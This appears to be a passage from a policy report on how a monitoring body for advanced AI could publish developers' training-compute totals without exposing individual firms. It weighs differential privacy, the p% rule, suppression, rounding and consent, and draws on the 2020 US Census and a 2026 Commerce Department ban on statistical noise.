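Offices also use methods that borrow ideas from differential privacy without its full guarantee. In *A Practical Method to Reduce Privacy Loss When Disclosing Statistics Based on Small Samples*, Chetty and Friedman (2019) add noise in proportion to the largest effect that any one record actually has on the statistic across many groups. They used this method for the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates social mobility in small neighbourhoods, and report that it usually protects privacy better and introduces less bias than withholding figures for small groups. The method relies on having many groups, which makes it harder to tell whose record set the size of the noise. A total for ten developers is a single group, and the largest effect in it is A's 40 units. The noise would be no smaller than under the standard guarantee, and anyone who learned its scale could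 work out A's figure.

The US Census Bureau had planned to put per-record differential privacy into regular use, and aimed to release the 2022 edition of County Business Patterns this way, according to its *Differential Privacy Methodology for County Business Patterns Data* (2023). The Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes a two-stage design in which per-record differential privacy protects each establishment's existence and the Bureau then adds further noise. A 2023 Census Bureau press release describes this further noise as not differentially private, which suggests that the Bureau did not want to rely on the weaker formal guarantee alone.

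On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, issued an order restricting the methods its statistical offices may use to protect data. The Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* now carries a notice that the Bureau is looking for alternatives because the order prohibits adding noise. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*, the order also bans the simpler multiplicative noise that this series has used for decades. The order does not apply to an international body, but it has halted the most prominent plan to publish regular business statistics with a guarantee of this kind.

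### What the largest developers would have to accept

Per-record differential privacy gives its weakest protection to A, B and C, and an agreement on advanced AI would achieve little if they refused to report. Seeman and colleagues defend this unequal protection by arguing that people may expect less privacy for large businesses than for small ones. Finley and colleagues add that large firms often have to publish statements about confidential values anyway. Webb and colleagues reply that giving some companies strictly weaker protection is hard to justify as public policy.

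Their own method has the same problem. The square-root scale gives every company the same μ, but A's interval extends only about 16% above its true value, while J's extends to more than three times its true value. They consider this reasonable because outsiders usually know a large employer's size more precisely, in percentage terms, than a small one's.

Outsiders do not always know more about larger AI developers. Epoch AI's chip estimates are tightest for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, and much looser for Google DeepMind, which is larger. A scale that blurs large developers' figures less than everyone else's could therefore give rivals the information they lack most.

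Per-record differential privacy would also give large secret projects the least protection against discovery. If a government secretly used 20 units and the body added noise of 10, a reader who knew the ten public developers' figures would detect the project 64% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. With the noise of about 57 that the standard guarantee requires for a 40-unit contributor at ε = 1, no reader could detect it more than 14% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

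For a single total, the body can state the price of any blur before it negotiates. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides changes of up to 10 units in one developer's figure at μ = 1, and hiding 12 units takes noise of 12. So

relative error of the total = largest share × percentage by which its holder's figure is blurred

Firm A has 40% of the compute. If it insisted on a blur of 30% in either direction, the total would have an error of 12%. If it had 1% of the compute, the same blur would produce an error of 0.3%. Business statisticians can offer wide blurs because their largest contributors usually make up a small part of a national total.

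A might reasonably accept such a trade-off. Suppose outside estimates put its compute between 28 and 52 units with 90% confidence. If the other nine developers combined their exact reports with a published total that had an error of 10, they would narrow that range only to about 30 to 50. With an exact total, they could calculate A's exact figure.

Repeated publication would weaken this protection. If the underlying figures stayed the same and the body published a total with fresh noise every quarter for five years, the same coalition could average out the noise and narrow A's range to about 36.5 to 43.5. Keeping μ at 1 over all twenty releases would require noise of about 45 units each time, making the totals as inaccurate as under the standard guarantee. In practice A's compute would grow, so rivals would learn less about any single quarter but could still estimate the trend.

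Governments would get less protection than companies. Suppose a reader knows every figure except those of A, B, D and F, the four developers in one state. With noise of 10 units and a 5% false alarm rate, that reader could distinguish the state's total of 76 units from a total of 60 about 48% of the time. For a change of 10 units at one company, the figure is 26%.

The experiments cannot show whether the methods would satisfy anyone at this scale. Seeman and colleagues left out groups of fewer than 100 establishments. The largest employer in the synthetic New Jersey data had 7,629 jobs, almost certainly no more than a few per cent of the state's total. Some of the tables included cells with as few contributors as a monitoring body would have. In the synthetic Rhode Island data, half of the industry codes had four establishments or fewer. But the published results combine the errors in these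 cells with errors in much larger ones. Webb and colleagues expect errors to be large in the smallest groups, because those groups need the most protection. An economist can ignore a bad figure for one small industry in one county, but a monitoring body could not ignore a bad main total, and that total would come from a group of only ten.

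## Protecting the figures without noise

Statistical offices published business totals for decades before differential privacy existed, and a few large firms dominated many of those totals. The offices usually test each figure, publish it exactly if it passes, and withhold, round or merge it if it fails. The ten-developer total of 100 easily passes the most common test. A monitoring body that relied on this test alone could publish the total exactly, instead of with a typical error of 57 units under standard differential privacy or about 10 under the weaker guarantees.

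### The p% rule

The second-largest contributor is usually the rival best placed to misuse a total, because it can subtract its own figure to get an upper limit on the largest contributor's. In the example, B subtracts 25 from 100 and learns that A used at most 75 units. As an estimate, 75 is 87.5% above A's actual 40, because it includes the 35 units used by the eight smaller developers.

Under the p% rule, an office chooses a percentage p and treats a total X as unsafe if

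X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions. At p = 10, the eight smaller developers must add up to at least 4 units to hide A from B. They add up to 35, so the total is safe. One test covers all 90 pairs of spy and target, because every other pair leaves the spy with a larger percentage error.

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical offices, recommends this rule for business tables. Its chapter on such tables, SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, shows why limiting the largest firm's share is not enough. If a total is 100,000 and the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000, no firm has more than half. But the second-largest firm can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest firm's at 51,000, only 2% too high.

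The rule would also have stopped the earlier release of three exact figures (100, 80 and 40) that let C work out B's compute. The 40 fails because it comes from a single developer, while the other two pass.

More detailed tables fail the rule more often. Suppose the monitoring body splits the total into three regions and applies the rule at p = 10.

| Region | Developers | Compute | Left after the two largest | Needed to pass | Result |
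|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A, B, D, F | 76 | 11 | 4 | Passes |
| East | C | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | Fails |
| South | E, G, H, I, J | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | Passes |

The East figure is just C's report. It would fail even if C ran a dozen data centres there and reported each one separately, because the office must add up everything that belongs to one company before applying the rule.

### Outside knowledge, coalitions and repeated releases

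The basic rule assumes that a rival works alone and knows nothing about the smaller contributors, but AI developers know more than that. An extended version, the (p,q) rule, covers cases where the second-largest contributor can already estimate the smaller ones' combined figure to within q%. A total is then unsafe if that combined figure is less than p/q times the largest contribution. With p = 10, the total of 100 becomes unsafe once B can estimate the other eight developers' 35 units to within about 11%.

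B might well manage that. Suppose its outside estimate of each rival has a typical error of 20%, slightly better than Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and B's estimate for the eight together is typically off by about 3.6 units, or 10%. Before the release, B's estimate of A's compute has a typical error of 8 units. Publishing an exact total would cut that to about 3.3 units, and publishing a total with noise of 10 units would cut it to 6.4.

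Rivals could also pool their reports. The rule covers this case if the office subtracts the whole coalition's figures instead of x₂ alone.

| Developers that pool their figures | Most that A could have used | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 87.5% |
| B and C | 60 | 50% |
| B, C and D | 52 | 30% |
| B to F | 44 | 10% |
| B to G | 42 | 5% |
| All nine | 40 | 0% |

At p = 10, the total is protected against a coalition of five firms but not six. Six competitors are unlikely to conspire, but one party could learn several firms' figures in other ways. SDCTools gives the example of a financial adviser who works for several of the firms. Firms could also announce their figures publicly. If C, D, E, F and G all published their compute, B could estimate A's to within 5% on its own.

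SDCTools advises against guarding every table against large coalitions, because an office usually cannot know who has pooled which figures. In a group of 100 firms, 99 might be listed companies whose published accounts expose the last firm's figure, and no office could check for this in every cell. A monitoring body with ten contributors could do so, but it would need to record what each developer had announced and repeat the check before each release.

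The rule also tests each total separately, so it does not stop someone from subtracting one total from another. The totals before and after D joined the agreement, 92 and 100, would both pass, but their difference is D's 8 units.

SDCTools says that offices must keep the value of p secret, and a small example shows why. Suppose a region contains only A and B, so its total of 65 fails the rule. The body instead publishes a range with a top of 69, the lowest value that satisfies the rule at p = 10. B subtracts its own 25 units from 69 and gets 44. If B knows that p is 10, it can divide 44 by 1.1 to get A's exact figure, 40. Under differential privacy, an office can publish both its method and its ε without weakening the protection. An international body would struggle to keep p secret, because its member governments would want to check how it produced the figures, and some of those governments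 host A's rivals.

### Antitrust thresholds

Competition authorities also worry about shared business figures, since rivals can use them to avoid competing. In 1996 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge surveys of health care prices and wages that fell within a "safety zone". A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of it, and the results could not let recipients identify any one contributor's figures.

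The ten-developer total fails because A has 40% of it. Leaving A out does not help, since B would then have 42% of the rest. No group of these developers would qualify. Each one used more than a third as much compute as all the smaller ones combined, so the largest member of any group has more than 25% of the group's total.

These terms are much stricter than the p% rule. If no contributor supplies more than 25% of the total, the contributors outside the top two supply at least half of it, and the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest contribution is at least three times the true value.

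Even so, the Justice Department withdrew the guidance containing the safety zone in February 2023, calling it "overly permissive" on information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. A senior Justice Department official had argued that pricing algorithms and other tools could make even aggregated data harmful to competition, according to Mondaq's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawal of Healthcare Antitrust Guidelines*. The agencies did not replace the thresholds. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance about collaboration between competitors, including data sharing.

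The most recent American thresholds come from a lawsuit against Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected costs, prices and production data from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their results. Under the proposed settlement in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), most of its reports on a large part of the national market would need at least three contributors, with none above 70%, and the data would have to be at least 45 days old on average. The law firm WSGR notes that these terms have the same structure as the old safety zone but looser limits, and cautions against reading them as a revival of it.

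The ten-developer total easily meets these limits, but they would be a poor test for a monitoring body. Three contributors with 70, 29 and 1 units would also meet them, yet the second could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the first's at 71. The settlement also bans all reports on sales, as well as participant lists and rankings that would help a reader work out which participant was which.

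The complaint is more useful than the thresholds because it describes what rivals did with masked figures. Agri Stats replaced the names of processing plants with line numbers in some tables, but it also gave subscribers a list of the participating plants. One table showed how many breeder chicks each plant's suppliers had received. Those chicks start laying about six months later. According to the complaint, this let processors forecast each other's chicken production. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that the company had no reason to expand because Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up".

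Training compute could serve the same purpose, since a large training run now suggests a more capable model some months later. The settlement would require data on production decisions to be at least 90 days old. A monitoring body could also delay its figures to reduce the commercial harm to developers without making the figures less accurate. But a delay of several months would make the statistics much less useful to governments that want early warning of a race.

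### Withholding figures

The traditional remedy for a figure that fails the p% rule is suppression, which in the regional table would mean withholding the East figure. If the body still published the total, anyone could subtract 76 and 9 from 100 and get C's 15 units. The body would therefore have to withhold a second figure, probably the South's 9. Readers could then work out only that East and South used 24 units together. E, which knows its own 5, could tell that C used at most 19. That is 27% above the true figure, so C would have enough protection.

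The body has withheld two of its three regional figures to protect one developer. If the South had also contained only one developer, the body would have needed to withhold all three, because C could have subtracted its own 15 from the 24 and learned that developer's exact figure.

Suppression quickly removes many figures from large tables. Webb and colleagues report that the quarterly census of American employment and wages suppresses about 60% of its roughly 3.6 million statistics. Even this protects only against weak attackers who use linear algebra on the published table and have no other information, while a monitoring body's attackers would include intelligence services.

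Blanks can also reveal information. If the East figure appeared last year and is missing this year, readers may guess that a developer has left the region or that one has come to dominate it. Unlike a noisy figure, a blank gives readers no estimate of how much computing a region does.

### Rounding and grouping

An office can also publish less detail. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) was about to protect its company surveys with noise when the Commerce Department prohibited the technique in June 2026. BEA chose aggregation and rounding instead, and said that its new method would let it publish more data. Under its policy, BEA now suppresses statistics only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening them or when coarsening would make them nearly useless.

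Coarsening has a long record as a supplement to other methods but a short one as the main protection, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*. An economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) who spent nearly 17 years at the Census Bureau expects users to lose a lot of local detail because of the change. For example, offices might replace a county's figure for brewery jobs with a statewide one, which would be much less useful to someone planning to open a brewery. This loss matters less to a monitoring body, whose most important figure is a world total.

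Grouping works well on the regional table. If the body merges East and South into "other regions", it publishes 76 and 24, which gives readers the same information as the table with two blanks and saves them the subtraction.

Rounding can also protect a total. If the body rounds to the nearest 20 units, the error is never more than 10 units, so a published 100 means the true total is between 90 and 110. If all nine other developers pooled their figures, they would learn only that A used between 30 and 50. With noise of 10, they could narrow A's use only to about 20 to 60, but the published total would be more than 10 units wrong about a third of the time. For a single release, rounding is arguably the better choice.

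Rounding protects developers less when the body publishes regularly. In the next table, A's compute stays at 40 while the other nine developers' compute grows, and those nine pool their figures every quarter.

| Quarter | Other nine developers | True total | Published total | Range for A from this quarter | Range for A from all quarters so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 |
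| 2 | 68 | 108 | 100 | 22 to 42 | 30 to 42 |
| 3 | 74 | 114 | 120 | 36 to 56 | 36 to 42 |

After three quarters, the coalition has narrowed A's compute to a range of 6 units. Three totals with fresh noise of 10 would have left it with a range of about 29 to 51. How fast the information leaks depends on where the true totals fall, so the body could not promise developers how much protection they would have after a year.

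Rounding can expose even the smallest developer when the total is near a rounding boundary. If the other nine used 109.8 units and J adds its 0.4, the published total changes from 100 to 120, and a reader who knows the other nine figures learns that J was in the data.

These weaknesses matter only against well-informed rivals, and ordinary readers lose very little from rounding. If total training compute grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, about fourfold a year, it would rise by roughly 41% each quarter. Rounding errors of 10 units on a total of 100 would not hide a trend that steep.

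Coarsening works less well for counts, because it removes the distinctions that readers care about. The UK's Office for National Statistics has protected some census results with what its *Overview of statistical disclosure control* calls "the 10-5 rule", which withholds counts below 10 and rounds the rest to the nearest 5. With ten developers, the rule would withhold every count except ten. The monitoring body could instead report that "0 to 2" developers had a serious incident. That range would not mislead readers, whereas a noisy count at ε = 1 would lead them to confuse zero with one 27% of the time. But the range would not tell the public whether an incident had happened.

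### Publishing with the contributors' permission

A monitoring body could easily ask ten developers for permission to publish a figure, which a statistical office cannot do with millions of people. Business statisticians already ask their largest contributors for this permission, known as a waiver, and adjust the p% rule when a firm grants one. They then find the largest firm that has not given a waiver and check whether the figure protects that firm.

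Suppose D leaves the North region. The remaining developers, A, B and F, used 68 units in total, and F's 3 units are too few to hide A at p = 10. If A gives a waiver, the body needs to hide only B. That takes 2.5 units, which F's 3 units cover, so the body can publish the total without a waiver from B or F.

According to SDCTools, European statistical offices go further with trade statistics and apply special protection only to companies that have asked for it, because the usual rules would blank out a very large part of such detailed tables. For a long time, few companies complained. A monitoring body is unlikely to get so few complaints when it handles secrets as valuable as training compute.

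Nuclear inspection offers a closer precedent. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the standard text for safeguards agreements between states and the International Atomic Energy Agency, forbids the agency to publish what it learns through an agreement. The agency may publish summarised information on nuclear material under safeguards, but only if its Board decides to and "the States directly concerned agree". Nine governments, including those of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, also voluntarily publish their plutonium holdings under guidelines agreed in 1997, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

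Under the safeguards text, states decide whether to publish a figure, but companies would bear most of the commercial harm from releasing compute figures. If a monitoring body adopted the same rule, a government could agree to publish a figure that its developers wanted to keep secret, or block one that they were happy to release. The body could require both the government and the developers to agree, but then more parties could refuse.

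Refusals create two problems. If every developer must agree before the body publishes the total, any of them can block it, including J with its 0.4 units. If the body instead publishes a total for those that agreed, readers can see who refused, and the refusal can reveal roughly what the developer wanted to hide. Suppose a developer starts an unusually large training run in one quarter out of five, and refuses permission in half of those quarters but only 5% of the others. A rival that knew these rates and saw a refusal would raise its estimate of the probability of a large run from 20% to 71%.

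The body could largely avoid this by having developers agree, when they join, to the publication of a fixed list of tables for several years ahead. If a developer later changed its mind, the change would take effect only after a long notice period. With both rules in place, a refusal would reveal little about any particular quarter. But developers would have to accept the risk of publication before knowing their figures.

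The largest developers would probably also want their rivals to agree, as meat processors did according to the Agri Stats complaint. Tyson was reluctant to submit data for all its pork plants, so Agri Stats promised to bring in two of its competitors, JBS and Hormel, and both joined within the year. A monitoring body could offer developer A similar terms, under which A's permission would count only if B and C gave theirs. The body would publish the results to everyone, whereas Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to the processors' customers.

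## Setting the privacy loss and defending it: the 2020 Census

Rounding, grouping and permission might let a monitoring body avoid adding noise. If it does add noise, someone has to choose ε and defend the choice to governments that wanted a different one. The US Census Bureau had to choose and defend a value for the 2020 Census. It published the redistricting file, the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with an ε of 19.61. That was more than four times the value it had tested a year earlier, and critics still complained about the noise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned noise altogether.

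### How the Bureau added the noise

The redistricting file sorts the residents of each census block by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of housing. That makes 2,016 possible combinations per block and about 16 billion counts across the country's eight million blocks. With only 331 million residents, at least 98% of those counts must be zero.

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues explain the method in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022). The Bureau adds random noise from a bell-shaped distribution to counts at six levels, from the nation down to the block. It then works downwards, adjusting the noisy counts at each level so that none is negative and they add up to the counts at the level above.

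The Bureau tracked privacy loss with concentrated differential privacy, the variant used in the business-data methods. It gave the tables about people a total ρ of 2.56 and divided this among the levels. The last column of the table shows how small the noise would have been if the Bureau had used a level's whole share on one set of counts, such as population by race. The Bureau divided each share among several sets, so the real noise was larger.

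| Level | Share of the privacy budget | Least possible noise per count (standard deviation, people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 3.9 |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.9 |
| Census tract | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 3.1 |

Noise of this size is negligible in a city's population count but can noticeably change a tiny village's. The 2020 tables list two residents in Monowi, Nebraska, although its mayor told reporters that she lived there alone.

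The Bureau added no noise to each state's total population, the number of housing units in every block, or the number of facilities such as prisons and dormitories. State totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and the margins can be tiny. New York lost a seat after the 2020 Census and would have kept it with 89 more residents, so officials could not have defended adding even a small random number to the totals.

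### What the adjustment does to the figures

Noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so its errors tend to cancel when users add many counts together. The adjustment pushes counts for similar places in the same direction, so its errors remain in the total.

Suppose 300 members of an ethnic group live in ten blocks of a county, 30 in each, and none live in the other 90 blocks. The Bureau adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each block's count. About half of those 90 blocks now have a negative count, which the adjustment must raise to zero. The hundred counts then add up to more than 300, so the adjustment has to lower the positive ones to bring the total back to 300. If it picks the valid counts closest to the noisy ones, it removes about 2.7 people from each of the group's ten blocks and adds about 27 people in total to the other 90.

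The same thing would happen to AI statistics. Suppose developer J, which uses 0.4 units, were the only developer in its region, and the monitoring body added noise of 10 units to regional totals before publishing them. If it replaced negative totals with zero, J's region would appear to use 4.2 units on average, about ten times the true amount. Publishing the negative totals would look odd but keep the average correct.

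### How ε rose to 19.61

The Bureau tested its method on 2010 Census data and released the results so that users could compare them with the tables they already had. Demographers, redistricting specialists, civil-rights groups and tribal leaders found errors they considered unacceptable. Tribal lands were a particular problem because many cross county lines, so the Bureau had to assemble their totals from many small, noisy pieces. The Bureau responded by giving tribal areas their own branch of the hierarchy and raising ε.

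| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Factor e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration data, lower setting | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Demonstration data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 200,000 |
| Final redistricting file, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 330 million |

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of the Bureau's senior officials, made the final decision. It aimed to keep the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group within 5 percentage points of the true census share at least 95% of the time in any area with at least 500 people.

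Users could see the errors in the demonstration data and complain about them, but nobody could point to a person whom a higher ε would expose, so nearly all the pressure was to raise ε. A monitoring body would probably face pressure to lower it, since the developers with the most to lose from disclosure would be few, well informed and able to afford lawyers.

### What an ε of 19.61 is worth

The Bureau's reconstruction attack did little better than guessing against the 2020 method, even for the people most exposed in 2010, although a privacy loss of 19.61 taken at face value offers almost no guarantee.

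The ε is large partly because, for bell-shaped noise, it covers extremely rare outcomes, down to a probability of one in ten billion in the Bureau's case. A detection test gives a better idea of the risk. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's census record, has the noisy figures for every level, and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. With a ρ of 2.56, this attacker can detect a change in the remaining person's record at most 73% of the time. With the block-level figures alone, the limit is 12%. Real attackers know far less, which helps explain why they do worse still.

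So a monitoring body could not simply copy the Bureau's number. Suppose it wanted to publish the ten developers' total of 100 units with "the same protection as the 2020 Census" and used the figure for people. The typical error would be 3.3 units with Laplace noise at ε = 17.14 and 17.7 units with Gaussian noise at ρ = 2.56. The difference would matter to Developer A, because with the Laplace noise its nine rivals could pool their reports and estimate its 40 units to within a few units.

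### How large the errors were

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues published the best-known criticism, *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021). They used computers to draw many possible electoral maps from the 2010 counts and from the Bureau's two demonstration versions, then compared the results. The noisy versions systematically undercounted people in racially or politically mixed precincts. The adjustment would be expected to produce this kind of bias.

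They also thought the noise would probably break the rule that electoral districts must have equal populations. American courts apply this rule very strictly to congressional districts, and in 2002 federal judges rejected a Pennsylvania map over a difference of 19 people. A map-maker who uses noisy counts to balance districts to within one person cannot know whether the confidential counts are that close.

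Kenny and colleagues' tests drew several replies. The Bureau had raised ε by more than half since the less noisy of the two versions they tested, so the final file was more accurate than either. The 2010 counts were also an imperfect benchmark, because swapping had already altered their racial composition. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) ran separate tests on reconstructed data for Texas and found that map-makers could still balance populations tolerably well and that courts could still detect racially polarised voting.

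Kenny and colleagues had also shown that someone could predict voters' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods about as well with the noisy data, which they took as a sign of weak protection. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that such a prediction does not depend on whether the voter filled in a census form. This was the same disagreement as the one over Jane Doe of Lincoln County.

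The most useful later evidence comes from *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), which separates the effect of the noise from that of the adjustment. Several of the same critics examined the noisy counts before adjustment and two separate runs of the full method on 2010 data. The unadjusted counts were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment removed much of that noise, and the finished tables were about as accurate as those made by swapping. Errors were generally no larger than those from other sources, but could be substantial in places with few residents.

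Those other sources of error are large. The Bureau checks each census with a separate survey, and the one for 2020 suggested that the count had missed 3.3% of Black residents, 5% of Hispanic residents and 5.6% of American Indians living on reservations. Florida's count was about 3.5% too low, or roughly 750,000 people. The national total was close to correct, partly because the Bureau had counted other people twice.

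That comparison makes the noise look trivial, but it did not satisfy critics, because the Bureau deliberately made its block counts less accurate, whereas it had not meant to miss those Floridians. A monitoring body would face the same objection even if its noise were far smaller than the differences in how developers count their own compute.

### Three lawsuits and no ruling on noise

Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data, and 16 other states supported it. In June the court refused to block the method and dismissed many of the claims, according to EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021). EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief supporting the Census Bureau. The state then dropped the suit, and the Bureau released the data in August.

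The second suit had a narrower aim and did better. In October 2022 Justin Phillips, a Columbia University professor, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the noisy counts from before the adjustment, to measure how much distortion the adjustment added. The Bureau announced in January 2023 that it would release these counts for 2010, and on 27 March it added those for 2020. Phillips withdrew his suit two weeks later, according to the American Redistricting Project.

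Releasing the unadjusted counts caused no additional privacy loss, because the guarantee's ε already covered them. If the Bureau had published them with the redistricting file, researchers could have measured the adjustment's errors two years sooner.

The third suit is still in the courts. America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, filed it in September 2025 on behalf of two Florida Republican groups and others. The Department of Commerce's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* says the suit challenges differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates for dormitories and other group housing that had not reported their numbers. The plaintiffs wanted the court to declare the 2020 Census unlawful, order a new version without differential privacy and keep the method out of the 2030 Census.

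They argued that noise had skewed state totals and moved House seats from Republican to Democratic states. The state totals had no noise, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families pointed out in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*. Abowd called the claim that they had noise "a lie" in Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*.

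A three-judge court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They filed a new complaint two weeks later, and on 7 July the court dismissed it 2–1 for lack of standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court, where they argue, among other things, that they had six years to sue, not four (*Jurisdictional Statement*, 2026).

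In its October *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. Voters who had joined the case to defend the census filed their own brief against the appeal the same week, as Pedroso (2026) reported in *ICYMI*. The department's motion raises two questions, one about standing to challenge the group-housing estimates and one about the deadline. Neither question concerns noise, so the Court could decide the appeal without considering differential privacy.

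Alabama sued before the data came out, and the Florida plaintiffs sued four years after. Neither case produced a ruling on whether the Bureau may add noise to redistricting data. The executive branch had settled the question by order by the time the Florida case reached the Supreme Court.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) requires the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to protect their statistics by coarsening wherever they can. They may withhold figures only as a last resort, and they may not add noise to any product. Before each release, the bureau's director and the Department's lawyers must also review which laws apply.

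The Department's stated reason for the order is that its primary objective is to give the public accurate and objective information. The order contains no estimate of how much error noise had caused and no accuracy standard for whatever replaces it. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says that noise had led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. The Bureau also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so it cannot go back to the method it used from 1990 to 2010 and has to design a new one for 2030.

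Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, objects to the order on technical grounds in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. Records are much easier to reconstruct when every published figure is exact. He argues that coarsening and suppression work well when an office publishes a few broad figures, but that in a release as detailed as the census, they either remove most of the useful information or leave the data open to attack. He also says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

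His argument is strong for the census but weaker for a monitoring body, which would publish a few broad figures about ten developers. The argument would still apply if the body published rounded totals every quarter, because each new exact statement gives the attacker another equation.

The economist Lars Vilhuber, who helped create the Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, told Talking Points Memo that when his team designed the series, it simulated protecting the data by suppression instead of noise and found that only about 10% of the figures would have remained.

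Other critics question the motive for the ban. Abowd believes that its supporters want block-level data on citizenship without privacy protection to find out where noncitizens live. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, had complained in 2025 that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The complaint shows what one influential supporter wanted but not why the Department acted, and Bureau officials have denied any political objective.

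The Data Foundation, a non-partisan group in Washington, takes no position on whether the order should stand. Its *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026) separates two decisions that people tend to confuse. Accountable officials should decide how much risk to confidentiality the public should accept and how much accuracy it should give up in return, while statisticians should decide which method reaches that balance with the least damage. The group reads the order as mainly the first kind of decision, a judgment about how far an office may alter published values, but admits that the boundary is unclear. It also concedes that coarsening has a virtue, since a rounded figure is less precise but still true.

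That reading is generous. The order would fit the Foundation's first category neatly if the Department had set a maximum error and a maximum risk and left the method to its statisticians. Instead, the Department set no such limits and prohibited a specific method. The order forbids a noisy county total that is off by two people but allows a bureau to replace the same total with a range hundreds wide.

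### What has happened since

The Bureau announced on 4 August that it was delaying the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, and gave no new date. A month later, the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, told the Commerce Secretary that the delay was a direct result of the order. The Bureau expects to need until 2029 to move the whole survey to permitted methods. It plans to release a sample of its new approach to the 2030 Census for public comment in mid-2027.

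In July the Department gave assurances that the order would not end any statistical product. On 2 August, at the largest annual meeting of American statisticians, Bureau officials conceded that they would no longer be able to publish some data, according to audience members' notes obtained by Talking Points Memo (*Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). Data on small populations are the most likely to disappear from the tables. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), so even county figures may be hard to publish there.

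The ban leaves many products unaffected, at least for now. The order does not apply to data that the Bureau has already published, and most of its economic indicators already relied on suppression rather than noise. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that researchers who work with confidential records in secure centres may still use noise in what they publish. Some workforce statistics will keep their noise for the time being, because the states that supply the records require it in their agreements with the Bureau.

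The Department also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). This matters to any office that uses judgment in protecting its data, because users have to trust that the person choosing the method has no stake in the result.

### What governments would demand of a monitoring body

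The order does not bind an international organisation, but the United States hosts many of the largest AI developers, and American delegates might well bring their government's view of noise to the negotiations. Even without the American delegates, member governments would probably insist on exact values for any figure that triggers an obligation, as American states do for the count that allocates House seats. An agreement might, for example, cap each country's training compute or charge members in proportion to it.

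Exact totals are safe for American states because even the smallest has more than half a million residents. The regional table has only ten developers, spread over three regions. If each region is a country, an exact total for East would reveal C's 15 units. An exact total for North would be almost as harmful, because B, D and F could together subtract their own 36 units from the 76 and learn A's compute exactly. With only a noisy world total, even all nine rivals together could not do that.

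The body could settle obligations privately by giving each government its own exact figure and publishing noisy ones. Governments would have to accept that they could not check one another's dues or compliance from public data, so inspectors would have to vouch for the exact figures.

The Data Foundation's division of labour is a sensible way to set ε. The member governments would decide how much error they can accept in the total and how wide a range each developer needs around its true value, and statisticians would turn those decisions into a method and a privacy loss. Few delegates could say whether they prefer ε = 2 or ε = 3, but all would have an opinion on whether rivals should be able to estimate A's compute to within 10 units.

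The governments would need to fix both limits before seeing any results. The Bureau's ε more than quadrupled while it was trying to satisfy its users, and a body that promised only accuracy would face the same pressure to raise it. If a table cannot meet both limits, the body should drop the table rather than quietly relax one of them.

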